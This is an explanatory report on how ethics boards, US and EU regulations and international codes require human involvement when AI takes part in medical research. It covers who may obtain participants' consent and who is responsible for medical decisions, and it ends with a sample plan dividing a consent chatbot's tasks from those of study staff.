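# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI in medical research: who obtains consent and who makes medical decisions

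## What do ethics boards require when AI takes part in medical research?

Human-in-the-loop requirements mean that a person must act or give approval before an AI system's output takes effect. In medical research, they mostly apply when someone agrees to join a study and when someone decides how to diagnose or treat a participant. Many of these requirements come from ethics boards, the committees that must approve research on people before it starts. These committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and usually research ethics committees elsewhere.

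North Carolina State University has one of the more explicit rules. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI) in Human Subjects Research*, which the university's board updated in May 2025, allows an AI tool to answer participants' questions on the investigators' behalf if it gives only factual and verifiable information. The tool may not obtain consent by itself. A human investigator who is on the study's staff list and has completed the relevant training must be present, unless the board has waived consent or found the study exempt.

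A month later, NC State University's *Supplemental AI Form* (2025), which researchers fill in for each AI tool, stated more bluntly that "use of AI for consent is not allowable". Read literally, that would bar AI from consent altogether. The May guidance is looser. It allows AI to translate consent documents if a human translator verifies the result, and it allows a chatbot to answer questions, which is a large part of a consent conversation. The sensible reading is that AI may help with consent but cannot obtain it. Neither document defines "present", so a team that enrols people by video or through an app would need to ask the board.

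Not every board goes this far. The University of Wisconsin–La Crosse's *IRB Tipsheet* of August 2025 does not ban AI tools that give participants consent information. It lists such a tool as one example of AI acting as an extension of the researcher.

### The board, the investigator and consent

An ethics board reviews a study's plan before anyone enrols. At NC State, the board asks what the research is about, why it is important and how the researcher plans to carry it out, including who will take part and how the team will collect and store their data. According to NC State University's *Human Subjects (IRB)*, the full board consists of faculty, staff, students and community members, both scientists and non-scientists. Such a panel is better placed to judge whether a plan protects participants than to certify that a diagnostic program outperforms doctors.

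The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Informed Consent FAQs* explain that the duty to obtain consent falls on an investigator, a person responsible for conducting the study. Universities keep track of who may carry out this duty. Iowa State University's *Training Researchers Must Complete Before Conducting Human Subjects Research* is typical in requiring everyone who obtains consent to complete training and be named in the application to the board. Under NC State University's *Administrators Supporting Research*, research administrators must stay out of the consent process unless the approved protocol (the study's plan) gives them a part in it. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, some trainees may join a consent conversation only under the direct and constant supervision of a qualified staff investigator, and they may not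 sign the form.

NC State also bars capable people who are not on the list from obtaining consent, so its rule against AI is not simply suspicion of machines. A person can do the training and join the list, but NC State offers no such route to software.

Even when a participant reads and signs the form, it matters who is in the room, because consent involves more than a signature. "Informed consent is a process, not just a form," the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) wrote in its *Tips on Informed Consent*, advice that dates from 1993. HHS has described the process as communication between investigator and participant that begins with the first approach, even a flyer, and continues until the study ends. A participant may sign without understanding the study, or may understand it and later want to leave. NC State therefore makes the principal investigator responsible for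 seeing that participants adequately understand the study, and wants them to be able to leave easily at any time.

AI can enter the consent process at many points, and NC State University wants a human check at several of them. When AI helps find participants, a person should check that recruitment reaches the intended groups. If an AI system might write overly persuasive messages or target vulnerable people, researchers should drop it, step in, or change the design. Participants should know when they are dealing with generative AI, and they need a clear way to ask for a human. Consent materials should also state plainly what is still unknown about the AI.

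The rule on presence has two narrow exceptions, waivers of consent and exempt studies. With a waiver, a board lets researchers skip some or all of the usual consent steps. Oklahoma State University gives the usual criteria: the research carries no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without it, and participants get further information afterwards where appropriate. Exempt studies are certain low-risk kinds of research that qualify for a shorter review. NC State University's *IRB: Forms and Templates* still requires them to include a consent process unless the researchers can give a scientific or participant-protection reason for leaving it out. The university's *Exemption Determination Request Instructions and Form* (2025) also requires researchers to follow the AI guidance and provide proof of training for team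 members who recruit participants and obtain their consent. In an exempt survey, a chatbot could perhaps run the consent step with nobody present. A trial in which an AI picks treatments would seldom qualify for either exception.

### AI that helps to run a study and AI that the study tests

An ethics board's requirements for AI depend heavily on the AI's role in the study. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (an executive order has federal agencies write "super intelligence" for AI) distinguishes research about an AI system from research that only uses one. Building a program to detect cancer in CT scans is research about AI. A team that has an existing model pull data from medical records or assign participants to groups is using AI without evaluating its safety or effectiveness.

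A slightly different distinction is more useful for protecting participants. AI is a study tool when it helps to run the study, for instance by recruiting people or answering their questions. It is an intervention when the study tests its effect on participants. A chatbot that answers questions about a drug trial is a study tool, but it becomes the intervention if researchers randomly assign people to the chatbot or a nurse to find out which leaves them better informed. If a team tests an algorithm on stored scans, the algorithm is not yet an intervention, because nobody's care depends on it. NC State asks applicants whether they are developing or testing a model with no impact on care, or running a real-world trial that affects care.

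NC State University has two further rules for studies in which AI is the intervention. Depending on its assessment of the risk, the ethics board will require investigators to directly monitor interactions between the AI and participants, for example when the system influences mental health or behaviour. In studies with health-related outcomes, the team must also run a current best practice or the standard of care at the same time, to corroborate the AI's output. The standard of care is the treatment or procedure that competent clinicians now use for a condition. For example, if an AI reads a scan for signs of stroke, the hospital also does its usual reading.

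The requirement to run standard care alongside the AI is less firm than that "must" suggests. In its application instructions, the board asks for a concurrent, already reliable intervention "if appropriate to the risk assessment", and says that studies reviewed by the full board will likely need one. It also interprets the federal rules on investigational medical devices as requiring the same. The board never specifies which answer prevails when the AI and the standard of care disagree, which is the case that matters most to the patient. Applicants have to describe the "clinical back-up" themselves.

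NC State also has no rule that a clinician must make every medical decision. On the supplemental form, researchers can state either that the AI will "inform" decisions, meaning that it supports the people who decide, or that it will "drive" them, meaning that it decides independently. In its guidance, the board asks whether anyone or anything acts autonomously on the algorithm's decisions, and how the algorithm might go wrong. It wants researchers to keep control over the final interpretation of data, and to have full knowledge and control of interventions "when possible". The guidance leans strongly towards human decision-making but does not forbid AI from making decisions, so a team with a good enough safety plan could presumably win approval for an AI that does.

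### Red flags at UC Irvine

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subject Research*, the University of California, Irvine distinguishes restrictions, which are uses of AI it does not currently allow, from red flags, which it could allow after further analysis with its research protection staff and other experts. As of April 2026, the red flags include "AI making decisions or recommendations that affect research subjects." This covers AI that only advises a doctor as well as AI that acts alone. Researchers whose study raises a red flag must work with the university's lawyers, privacy offices and information security staff, and also with a separate committee if the study involves health data.

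UCI's *WORKSHEET* (August 2026) prompts board members to consider whether AI outputs will reach participants before an investigator has reviewed them, whether those outputs will influence clinical decisions, and whether the AI works from fixed rules or with some autonomy, which makes its outputs harder to predict and verify. It has separate prompts for AI in research administration and for novel AI tools. Members need not complete or keep the worksheet, so its prompts are aids to judgement and not conditions of approval.

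UCI's only firm requirement on consent is that a qualified human translator verify any AI translation. It has no rule like NC State's that a human investigator must be present at consent. UCI is more definite about medical responsibility, though its rule concerns ordinary care at the university's hospitals. Clinicians who use approved AI features in patient records remain fully responsible for verifying the content before they sign the note.

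### Does any board ask AI to prove that it is better?

Neither NC State nor UCI requires AI to show better judgement than doctors before it can make decisions, and nor do the NIH and La Crosse pages on AI research. The closest UCI comes is to ask, among its points to consider, "Is there evidence that the system does what it says it can do?" A system could meet that standard and still perform worse than a doctor. NC State asks about training data, likely mistakes and monitoring for bias. Its rule on concurrent standard care would produce a comparison between the AI and current practice, but the board attaches no consequence to the result, so an AI that did better than standard care in one study would still have to be used alongside it in the next.

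The May 2024 version of UCI's *Artificial Intelligence + Human Research* raised almost the same red flag over AI decisions as the April 2026 list. The board kept the flag even though medical AI improved a great deal between the two, and it names no level of performance at which it would remove the flag.

A board would hesitate to require proof that an AI is better before allowing any trial, because researchers need trials to get that proof. It could still ask for strong evidence before letting a team remove the human supervisor within a trial. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* comes closer to this condition than the boards do. Its five-level framework requires progressively stronger evidence for AI functions that influence treatment, but it also requires progressively stronger oversight, so good evidence does not remove the need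 for supervision.

The best-known case for letting AI act alone once it is superior comes from outside the ethics boards and concerns medical care in general. Emanuel and colleagues made it in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an opinion essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August. Ezekiel Emanuel is an oncologist and bioethicist, and one of his co-authors, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI. Emanuel and colleagues argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: drawing out relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who rely on it lose skill.

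Their key claim is that when "AI-alone performance is consistently superior to human-alone performance," AI alone also outperforms a human and AI working together, and a human who steps in to correct the AI is likely to make the results worse. This combines a forecast with an empirical generalisation. It leads to a rule about what people may do once one adds that patients should get the best care available, which they plainly believe. They expect "superior autonomous AI" to be ready for some real-world medical tasks by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Institutions are not ready for this, because regulation and liability rules are still based on a human supervising the AI, as the medical reference service epocrates pointed out in its summary.

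Professional bodies take the opposite view. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making", a position that Emanuel and colleagues quote and reject. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop", but he prefaced this with "as it is today", a qualification missing from the College's statement as quoted. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, was more cautious than hostile. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he called the prediction bold and thought that medicine's long experience with quality improvement gave reason for care.

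### Three separate claims

NC State explicitly requires a person to obtain consent. The requirement concerns who may hold a responsibility towards the participant, so an AI would not satisfy it even if it explained the trial more clearly than any nurse.

Another requirement is that a clinician make the medical decisions. The College of Physicians states this explicitly, while NC State and UCI address it indirectly, through monitoring, back-up and extra review. People support this requirement for at least two reasons. They may believe that doctors judge better than machines, or that someone has to answer for the outcome. Evidence that AI judges better than doctors would weaken the first reason but not the second.

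The claim that AI may decide alone once it is shown to produce better results contradicts the view that a clinician must always decide. But it has little bearing on consent, which is not among the five tasks that Emanuel and colleagues list. Someone could accept their whole argument, let an AI choose the treatment in a trial, and still want a trained person to discuss consent with each participant in person beforehand.

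## Which laws and codes call for a qualified person?

North Carolina State's rule that a trained human must be present at consent is stricter than the federal regulation behind it, which requires an investigator to obtain consent but does not define "investigator". The rules for drug trials leave less room for AI to obtain consent. European law leaves even less, because a qualified member of the trial team must interview the participant and sign the form. The texts agree more closely on medical decisions. Most make a doctor responsible for them, but few require a doctor to make each one.

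### Consent under the two American rules

Two sets of federal rules govern consent in American research, and many trials fall under both. The Common Rule (45 CFR part 46) covers research that federal agencies conduct or support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for trials of the drugs, devices and other products it regulates.

Section 46.116 of the Common Rule, as printed in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires an investigator to obtain a person's "legally effective informed consent" before involving them in research. The investigator must give the person enough opportunity to discuss and consider the study, and must use language the person understands. The section does not specify who should take part in that discussion, what training the investigator needs, or whether anyone has to be present in person.

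The rule's drafters clearly had a human in mind. They described an investigator as a "professional or student", and interaction as communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject. In the short-form procedure, where someone presents the study aloud before a witness, "the person actually obtaining consent" must sign a summary of what they said. The ordinary form requires only the participant's signature, which can be electronic. Someone may also read the form to the participant, but the rule does not specify who.

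The Common Rule assumes that a human obtains consent but does not clearly require one. A research team could reasonably argue that a named investigator still obtains consent when software explains the study, takes questions and collects the signature. But an investigator who never checked what the software told participants would struggle to show that their consent was informed.

FDA's section 50.20, in *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* on the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), is worded almost identically, except that it requires an opportunity to "consider" taking part and doesn't mention discussion. FDA's 2014 draft guidance, *Informed Consent Information Sheet*, interprets the rule as including time to ask questions and get answers. It recommends that "a person knowledgeable about the clinical investigation" conduct a consent interview. FDA finalised the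 guidance in August 2023. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *FDA Finalizes Guidance IRBs Clinical Investigators and Sponsors Informed Consent*, investigators may delegate the consent process but remain responsible for it, and the delegate should be knowledgeable and well trained, with relevant credentials.

FDA came closest to addressing AI in its 2016 guidance on electronic consent, issued jointly with OHRP. Under that guidance, an investigator in an FDA-regulated trial cannot delegate to the electronic system the authority to obtain consent. FDA issued the guidance years before chatbots could hold a passable consent conversation, but this passage is still the closest American rules come to banning consent by AI alone. Guidance is not binding by itself, but the passage interprets a regulation that is.

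### Why an AI cannot sign Form FDA 1572

The rules for drug trials define the investigator more specifically. Section 312.60 of eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (text as of June 2026) requires an investigator to obtain consent from each person who receives the drug. Section 312.3 defines the investigator as "an individual who actually conducts a clinical investigation".

In the drug-trial rules, "individual" is narrower than "person". The sponsor, which starts a trial and takes responsibility for it, is a "person" and may be a company, a government agency or a university. A sponsor-investigator, who also conducts the trial, must be an individual, and the definition expressly excludes any other kind of person. The drafters probably meant to exclude companies and didn't consider software. Still, American courts usually take "individual" to mean a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal*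 (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be an inventor because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an individual. A court would probably read the drug-trial rules the same way.

The required paperwork also suggests that an investigator must be a human. Under section 312.53, a sponsor may select only investigators "qualified by training and experience", and must collect a statement of qualifications and a signed Form FDA 1572 from each. By signing, investigators promise to "personally conduct or supervise" the study and to ensure that it meets the consent requirements. According to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2010) about the form, investigators should give their full legal name, for example as it appears on a birth certificate, and a wilfully false statement is a crime. Software has no legal name and cannot be prosecuted. FDA can also disqualify investigators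 who repeatedly or deliberately break the rules.

An AI could still do much of the work of an investigator's assistants. The form has a space for the names of subinvestigators, the other individuals on the team, and FDA wants it to include those who make a "direct and significant contribution to the data". A research coordinator who recruits participants and collects data usually belongs on the list, while a pharmacist who prepares drugs for many studies at once does not. An AI that does the coordinator's job cannot be listed, because it is not an individual, but nothing in section 312.53 stops an investigator from using it under supervision, much as laboratories use automated analysers. An AI may therefore do most of a delegate's tasks, with the exception of obtaining consent, because of the 2016 guidance.

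Form 1572 does not apply to trials of medical devices, and an AI that is itself the intervention will often count as a device. The sponsor of a device trial must instead get a signed agreement with similar contents from each investigator.

Both sets of rules allow exceptions. A drug sponsor may ask FDA to waive a requirement of part 312 if it can satisfy the requirement's purpose in another way without significant and unreasonable risk to participants. FDA cannot use this power to waive the consent rules, which are in part 50. Under the Common Rule, the head of a federal department or agency may waive provisions for particular kinds of research if the alternative procedures are consistent with the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of American research ethics. An agency could lawfully use such a waiver to fund an experiment in which AI obtains consent, at least for research outside FDA's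 remit.

### Who answers for medical decisions?

The Common Rule does not assign medical decisions to anyone, and FDA's drug regulations do not require the investigator to be a physician. When the investigator is not one, FDA advises that a qualified physician, or a dentist where appropriate, should be a subinvestigator responsible for all trial-related medical decisions. In FDA guidance "should" marks a recommendation, so the US requirement is weaker than many researchers probably suppose. The binding rule is section 312.61, which allows the investigator to give the drug only to people under the investigator's personal supervision or that of a subinvestigator who answers to the investigator.

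FDA took its advice about physicians from an older version of ICH E6, the guideline on good clinical practice. ICH is the international council through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards. In January 2025 it adopted a thoroughly rewritten version, E6(R3), which applied in the European Union from that July and which FDA published as guidance in September.

Under E6(R3), a qualified physician or dentist has overall responsibility for participants' medical care and the medical decisions made on their behalf. Where local rules allow, another qualified healthcare professional may take that role. Other qualified professionals may provide the care and make the decisions. The guideline therefore distinguishes being responsible for a decision from making it. The older wording, which made a physician responsible for "all" such decisions, drew this distinction less clearly.

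That separation only partly helps the case for AI, because the people who decide in practice are still supposed to be healthcare professionals, and an AI is not one. However, a physician who has agreed to a trial plan in which an algorithm adjusts doses within fixed limits, and who can overrule the algorithm, has arguably kept overall responsibility. Randomised trials already have a similar arrangement, in which a computer assigns each participant's treatment, while a physician is responsible for whether the participant can safely be in the trial and can take them out of it.

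European law makes this recommendation binding. Article 28 of Regulation 536/2014, which governs drug trials in the EU, makes an appropriately qualified doctor or, where appropriate, a dentist responsible for participants' medical care. Article 49 requires the investigator to be a medical doctor or a member of a profession that the country recognises as suitable because of its scientific knowledge and experience in patient care. Everyone else who helps to conduct the trial must be suitably qualified by education, training and experience. That last requirement refers to "individuals", so it does not set out how to qualify software.

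The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, is less strict about requiring doctors. Its 2024 revision allows only individuals with appropriate education, training and qualifications, in ethics as well as science, to conduct medical research on people. A competent and qualified physician "or other researcher" must supervise. It makes physicians and other researchers responsible for protecting participants, and never the participants themselves, even after they have consented. The Declaration has no legal force of its own, but many ethics boards and journals expect researchers to follow it.

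Together, these texts allow an AI to choose treatments in a trial as long as a qualified human supervises it and is responsible for the result. None of them sets a level of performance above which human supervision is no longer required. For drug trials in the EU, the law requires the supervising human to be a doctor or dentist.

### Consent in the international codes and in Europe

E6(R3) is stricter about consent than about other tasks. An investigator may delegate trial activities in general to "persons or parties", including outside companies, after checking that they are qualified and while keeping suitable oversight. A company that runs an AI system for collecting symptom diaries could be such a party. For consent, the guideline refers instead to the investigator or delegated site staff. Whoever conducted the consent discussion signs and dates the form alongside the participant, attesting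 that the participant consented freely and appeared to understand the information.

Software probably could not give such an attestation. But the guideline lets researchers inform participants through video, images and interactive methods, and obtain consent remotely. An AI that explains the trial and answers questions would easily count as an interactive method, provided a staff member then holds the discussion they attest to.

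The Declaration of Helsinki assigns the task of seeking consent to "the physician or another qualified individual", who must first make sure that the potential participant has understood the information. The World Medical Association's 2024 revision accepts electronic as well as paper records of consent, but still leaves the task of seeking it to an individual.

The EU has the most demanding rule, and it comes as close as any of these texts to explicitly requiring a human. Article 29 of Regulation 536/2014 requires a prior interview with a member of the investigating team who is appropriately qualified under national law. The interviewer must pay attention to the individual participant's needs, verify that the participant has understood, and sign and date the consent form. An AI is not a team member qualified under national law and cannot sign as a person, though it might manage the explanation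 and perhaps even the check on understanding.

In a 2022 recommendation paper on decentralised trials, the European Commission, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the heads of the national medicines agencies accepted remote consent interviews in which the investigator and the potential participant can see each other and talk in real time. The UK's 2004 regulations on drug trials also made an interview with the investigator or another team member a condition of consent. In a 2018 joint statement, the UK's Health Research Authority and its medicines regulator, the MHRA, endorsed electronic consent methods but still expected participants to be able to ask the research team questions. Amended UK regulations, in force since April 2026, follow the principles of E6(R3).

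### When may research go ahead without a conversation?

Ethics boards can already approve much research that involves no consent conversation. The most common route is the consent waiver for minimal-risk research. The Common Rule has long included this waiver, and FDA added a close copy, section 50.22, to its regulations in December 2023.

Under the Common Rule, a board may waive consent entirely, or it may omit or alter some of the information that participants receive. If it alters consent, it must keep the general requirements, which include the opportunity to discuss the study. A board can therefore approve a low-risk study with no consent, but not one that asks for consent and denies people a discussion. A chatbot might provide that discussion, since the rule does not specify who must provide it.

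Boards may also let an investigator question people or search medical records to find suitable participants before anyone has consented, the stage at which many AI recruitment tools operate. In some low-risk studies they may waive the signed form, but the investigator still has to obtain consent.

In an emergency, FDA's section 50.23 allows an investigator to use an experimental product without consent on a dying patient who cannot give it, if there is no time to reach the patient's representative and no approved treatment is as likely to save the patient's life. The investigator and a physician from outside the study must both certify these facts in writing. If there is no time to get the outside physician's certification first, that physician must review the decision within five working days.

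Section 50.24 covers whole studies of emergency treatment, for instance in people who arrive at hospital unconscious. The ethics board needs the agreement of a licensed physician who is not involved in the study. The researchers must consult the communities where the study will take place, announce it publicly, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. The investigator also commits to trying to reach a representative of each patient while treatment could still work. An AI might well spot eligible patients faster than a doctor, but it could not supply the certificates. In some emergencies, the EU's Article 35 likewise lets researchers enrol a patient before seeking consent.

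Another EU exception is closer to what an AI might do. Article 30 covers certain low-risk trials that assign whole groups, such as hospitals, to one authorised drug or another. If national law permits, researchers can give people the information without an interview and count anyone who does not object as having consented. This is the clearest case in European drug law of valid consent without a conversation, and it applies only when the trial changes very little about a patient's care.

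Electronic consent changes how people communicate but does not remove anyone's duty. The law firm Hall Render's summary, *FDA Finalizes Its Informed Consent Guidance for IRBs, Clinical Investigators and Sponsors* (2023), says FDA acknowledges that technology may serve as an alternative to face-to-face interviews and paper forms. The 2016 guidance lets staff answer questions by telephone, video or live chat. A participant may be unable to tell a live chat with a nurse from one with an AI, but FDA distinguishes them by whether authorised study staff obtained the consent.

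Researchers have been slow to adopt electronic consent. In a May 2026 letter to FDA, the Milken Institute (2026), a think tank, wrote that about 40 per cent of studies used electronic consent platforms in 2025, although up to 80 per cent of cancer centres could use them. The institute wrote that regulators already permit electronic consent, but there are no common specifications, poorer sites lack resources, and nobody has clearly signalled that it is the expected approach. It asked FDA and OHRP to update their guidance to make electronic consent the expected default.

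### What have regulators said about AI in trials?

American regulators have paid more attention to the data behind AI, and to how far people can trust its output, than to AI taking over an investigator's duties. In October 2022 OHRP's advisory committee, SACHRP, approved ten answers about AI for ethics boards. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) covers when data collection counts as research, whether people can stay anonymous in large datasets, and harms to groups, but not whether an AI may obtain consent or make clinical decisions.

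SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants. Researchers often train models on existing records, and such work is frequently exempt from the Common Rule. When it is not exempt, a review board would very likely waive consent. The committee also thought that developing an AI tool for wider use should get the same oversight as developing a laboratory test. The quoted phrase already appears in the shorter July 2022 version of the recommendations, which HHS also publishes. HHS labels the committee's documents as advisory and not the official view of OHRP or the department.

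The speakers at OHRP's 2024 workshop, *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI*, gave their own opinions and disagreed about how much to tell participants. Sara Gerke, a law professor, thought it was sometimes unclear whether the Common Rule requires researchers to disclose their use of AI, but favoured disclosure for the sake of trust. She also thought AI could make consent easier to understand by tailoring it to the participant. Craig Lipset, who co-chairs an alliance for decentralised trials, thought that participants need not be told about AI used only to recruit them. NC State's policy, under which people should know when they are dealing with generative AI, is closer to Gerke's view.

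FDA has addressed AI that influences what happens to participants, but not AI that obtains consent. Its main document is a January 2025 draft guidance on AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about drugs. FDA asks sponsors to judge a model's risk by how much its output influences a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for ethics boards from a clinical trials centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, lists the draft guidance among its references.

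One of the draft's hypothetical examples is very close to autonomous medical judgement. A drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for a day after taking it. The sponsor now proposes to have an AI model sort participants by risk and to send the low-risk ones home. FDA rates the model's influence as high because the model alone would determine how each participant is monitored. A mistake could also kill someone, so FDA expects more evidence that the model is reliable, but it does not insist that a doctor approve each result. For this kind of decision, FDA seems more open to AI than the usual talk of human oversight suggests.

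In January 2026 FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. The first is that AI should be "human-centric by design", a phrase too general to establish whether a person must approve a given decision. The EMA had already called for a human-centred approach in a 2024 paper. FDA has since asked for comments on a pilot programme for AI in early-phase trials, including on what role investigators and patient groups should play in governing the AI. The Milken Institute replied that patients and investigators should have a required role, and that few ethics boards have systematic expertise in evaluating such systems.

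European research bodies have concentrated on other uses of AI. In May 2026, a forum of EU member states and research organisations issued the third version of its non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr, 2026), from a blog for research compliance staff, points out that the guidelines address researchers, their institutions and funders, but not ethics committees. They recommend that researchers disclose substantial use of generative AI, and they discourage its use in judging research proposals.

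### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It applies to high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need outside certification before sale and listed uses such as triage of emergency patients. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

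Apart from a special rule for identifying people by their biometric data, Article 14 does not require a human in the loop in the strict sense, meaning someone who must approve an output before it takes effect. An AI that adjusted a participant's medication by itself could comply if a competent person could follow what it was doing and intervene in time. How closely that person must watch depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

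The Act also has two exemptions for research. The first covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that builds a model only for its own trial may qualify, but a hospital that uses a commercial chatbot to recruit participants probably does not. The second covers research and testing before an AI system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a developer cannot rely on it to try out an AI on patients. When the AI is a medical device, such a trial must also meet the EU's rules on clinical investigations of devices. Neither exemption changes the drug-trial regulation, so a consent interview that Article 29 requires is still necessary.

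Article 14 will not apply to most trials for some time. As passed in 2024, the Act applies the high-risk requirements to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 14 does not bind AI medical devices in December 2026. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI applies earlier, from August 2026 under the original text, and would cover a commercial chatbot that answers participants' questions about a trial.

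## How are the conditions applied in a study?

Ethics boards review studies using an application form, a protocol, a consent form and, later, requests to change these documents. They do not observe most of the studies they approve. Whether a person stays in the loop therefore depends heavily on what the researchers write in advance and on whether their staff follow it.

Suppose a team is planning a trial of a new blood-pressure drug with 200 participants and wants a chatbot to answer questions from people deciding whether to join. The drug is the intervention, and the chatbot is a study tool. Boards differ widely in what they would want to know about it.

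### The application

A research team at the University of Michigan must first declare its use of AI. The application form has included questions about AI since May 2026, according to the university's *AI Use in Human Research Studies*. Researchers who use AI only to draft documents or summarise meetings can answer no. They must answer yes if AI interacts with participants, analyses research data or produces outputs that inform the study, and then state whether the tool comes from the university, an outside company or their own team.

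The board would learn little about supervision from these answers alone. Michigan expects researchers to explain in the protocol whether the AI is fixed, adaptive or working with limited human oversight, how much its outputs will count in final decisions, how people will check those outputs, and what happens after an error. Michigan sets no minimum for any of this, and limited human oversight does not disqualify a protocol. Board members therefore have to decide for themselves how much oversight a chatbot needs when it discusses side effects.

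The MRCT Center and WCG, a company that runs ethics boards, wrote a framework in 2025 to help with such decisions. Its first seven questions determine whether a study needs review and what kind, and a study with more than minimal risk goes to the full board. When the AI is the intervention, board members then ask whether it will run "autonomously or unsupervised" or whether a person must decide before anything changes. They also ask what safeguards keep human judgement in critical decisions and what training the staff who use the AI will get. The MRCT Center clearly prefers that professionals review the AI's outputs before those outputs influence anyone's care. However, the framework doesn't specify which answers should rule a study out, so a board could still approve one in which the AI runs unsupervised.

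MRCT Center's checklist for study tools is much shorter. It covers who is accountable for the AI, how the team validated it for its purpose, and whether people can review or override it "if necessary". This checklist applies to AI-written answers to participants' questions, and MRCT Center suggests that such uses could fall outside a board's remit. That seems wrong for a consent chatbot, because boards have to review how a study obtains consent, and a chatbot that misstates a drug's risks could do more harm than a diagnostic program whose output a doctor checks.

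Chuan Huang reviews AI studies for Emory University's institutional review board (IRB). In his slides, *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (2026), which are not official policy, he thinks an AI expert should usually look at a study if participants talk directly to generative AI that has no fixed script, if AI influences eligibility, safety, diagnosis or treatment, or if the AI's own actions could bypass meaningful human oversight. The expert only advises, and the board decides.

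Huang would not require the extra review for other studies, such as one in which a fixed model outlines brain tumours on old scans and nobody's care depends on the result. Mistakes in such a study are mainly a scientific problem. His test would require an expert review of the blood-pressure chatbot even though it plays no part in the drug treatment, while the MRCT Center's sorting might require little more than a checklist.

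### Washington's three stages

The University of Washington approves AI studies one stage at a time. Its guidance, dated August 2025, covers research led by its medical school that enrols the university's patients or uses their data. In stage 1, discovery, researchers build an algorithm, mostly from existing records. In stage 2, translation, they test how well it performs and look for risks. The AI may affect anyone's treatment or a clinical decision only in stage 3, deployment. Researchers must submit a new application or formally modify the old one for each further stage. The university's review board generally consults AI specialists for stages 2 and 3, and the full board is more likely to review stage 3.

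Stage 2 allows silent running, in which an AI works on real cases but the people giving care don't see its outputs. For example, a team could have a model predict which participants will faint on the new drug, then compare the predictions with what happened. This tests the AI with almost no risk from its errors.

A rule against affecting care also means that nobody acts if the hidden model correctly predicts that a participant is about to collapse. MRCT Center asks boards to consider whether participants should get clinically relevant results, and Washington refers researchers to separate guidance on returning results to individuals. A team would do well to address this problem before the model makes its first prediction, for example by deciding to analyse the outputs only after the participants have gone home.

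The MRCT Center, from which Washington took much of its approach, compares the three stages to the phases of drug testing. The comparison makes the AI rules look slightly better than they are, because a phase 1 drug trial already gives the drug to people, whereas an AI can complete two stages without affecting anyone. Researchers may therefore not see how doctors and patients respond to the AI until stage 3.

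Of these procedures, Washington's comes closest to requiring evidence that an AI works before it can influence patients' care. Stage 3 is for a "tested and validated" system, but the stage definitions don't require a specific level of accuracy or a comparison with doctors, so the board and its specialists judge each case. Even in stage 3, MRCT Center calls for "ongoing human oversight".

The blood-pressure chatbot would not go through the stages, because Washington treats AI that helps to run a study as a separate category. The team would still have to fill in the board's AI form. The guidance does not apply to a tool that the university's health system has already approved for care or business, as long as the researchers use it for the approved purpose. For example, they could record interviews with an approved transcription program without further review under the guidance, but the guidance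 would apply if they turned the program into a consent assistant.

### Dividing up the work

None of these boards prescribes how a team should share tasks between the AI and its staff. The researchers propose a division and the board accepts it or asks for more. For the blood-pressure trial, a careful plan might look like this:

| Task | The chatbot's part | The person's part | What the team records |
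|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the trial | Answers from the approved study documents | A listed coordinator reads the answers before meeting the participant | Full transcript and model version |
| Questions about the participant's own health or medicines | Hands over without answering | A study physician replies | Time of handover and the physician's answer |
| Distress, confusion or a request for a human | Stops and alerts staff | The coordinator on duty calls | Reason for the alert and time to the call |
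| Obtaining consent | None | A trained, listed staff member holds the discussion and signs | Name, date and signature |
| A serious or repeated fault | None | Any listed staff member can switch the chatbot off; the principal investigator decides whether it returns | Who switched it off, when and why |

The last row is easy to overlook. If only the principal investigator can stop the chatbot, it may keep repeating a dangerous answer all weekend while the investigator is away.

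*Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* proposes a stricter arrangement for device trials in Taiwan that use agentic AI (AI that carries out several steps of work by itself). The arrangement reserves some actions for people: changing the protocol or the statistical plan, withdrawing a participant after the AI flags a problem, and classifying and reporting serious harm. In each case, the AI recommends an action, and the principal investigator or a delegate reviews the evidence and authorises or overrides the recommendation. A record shows who made the decision, when and why. The principal investigator and the sponsor remain legally and ethically responsible.

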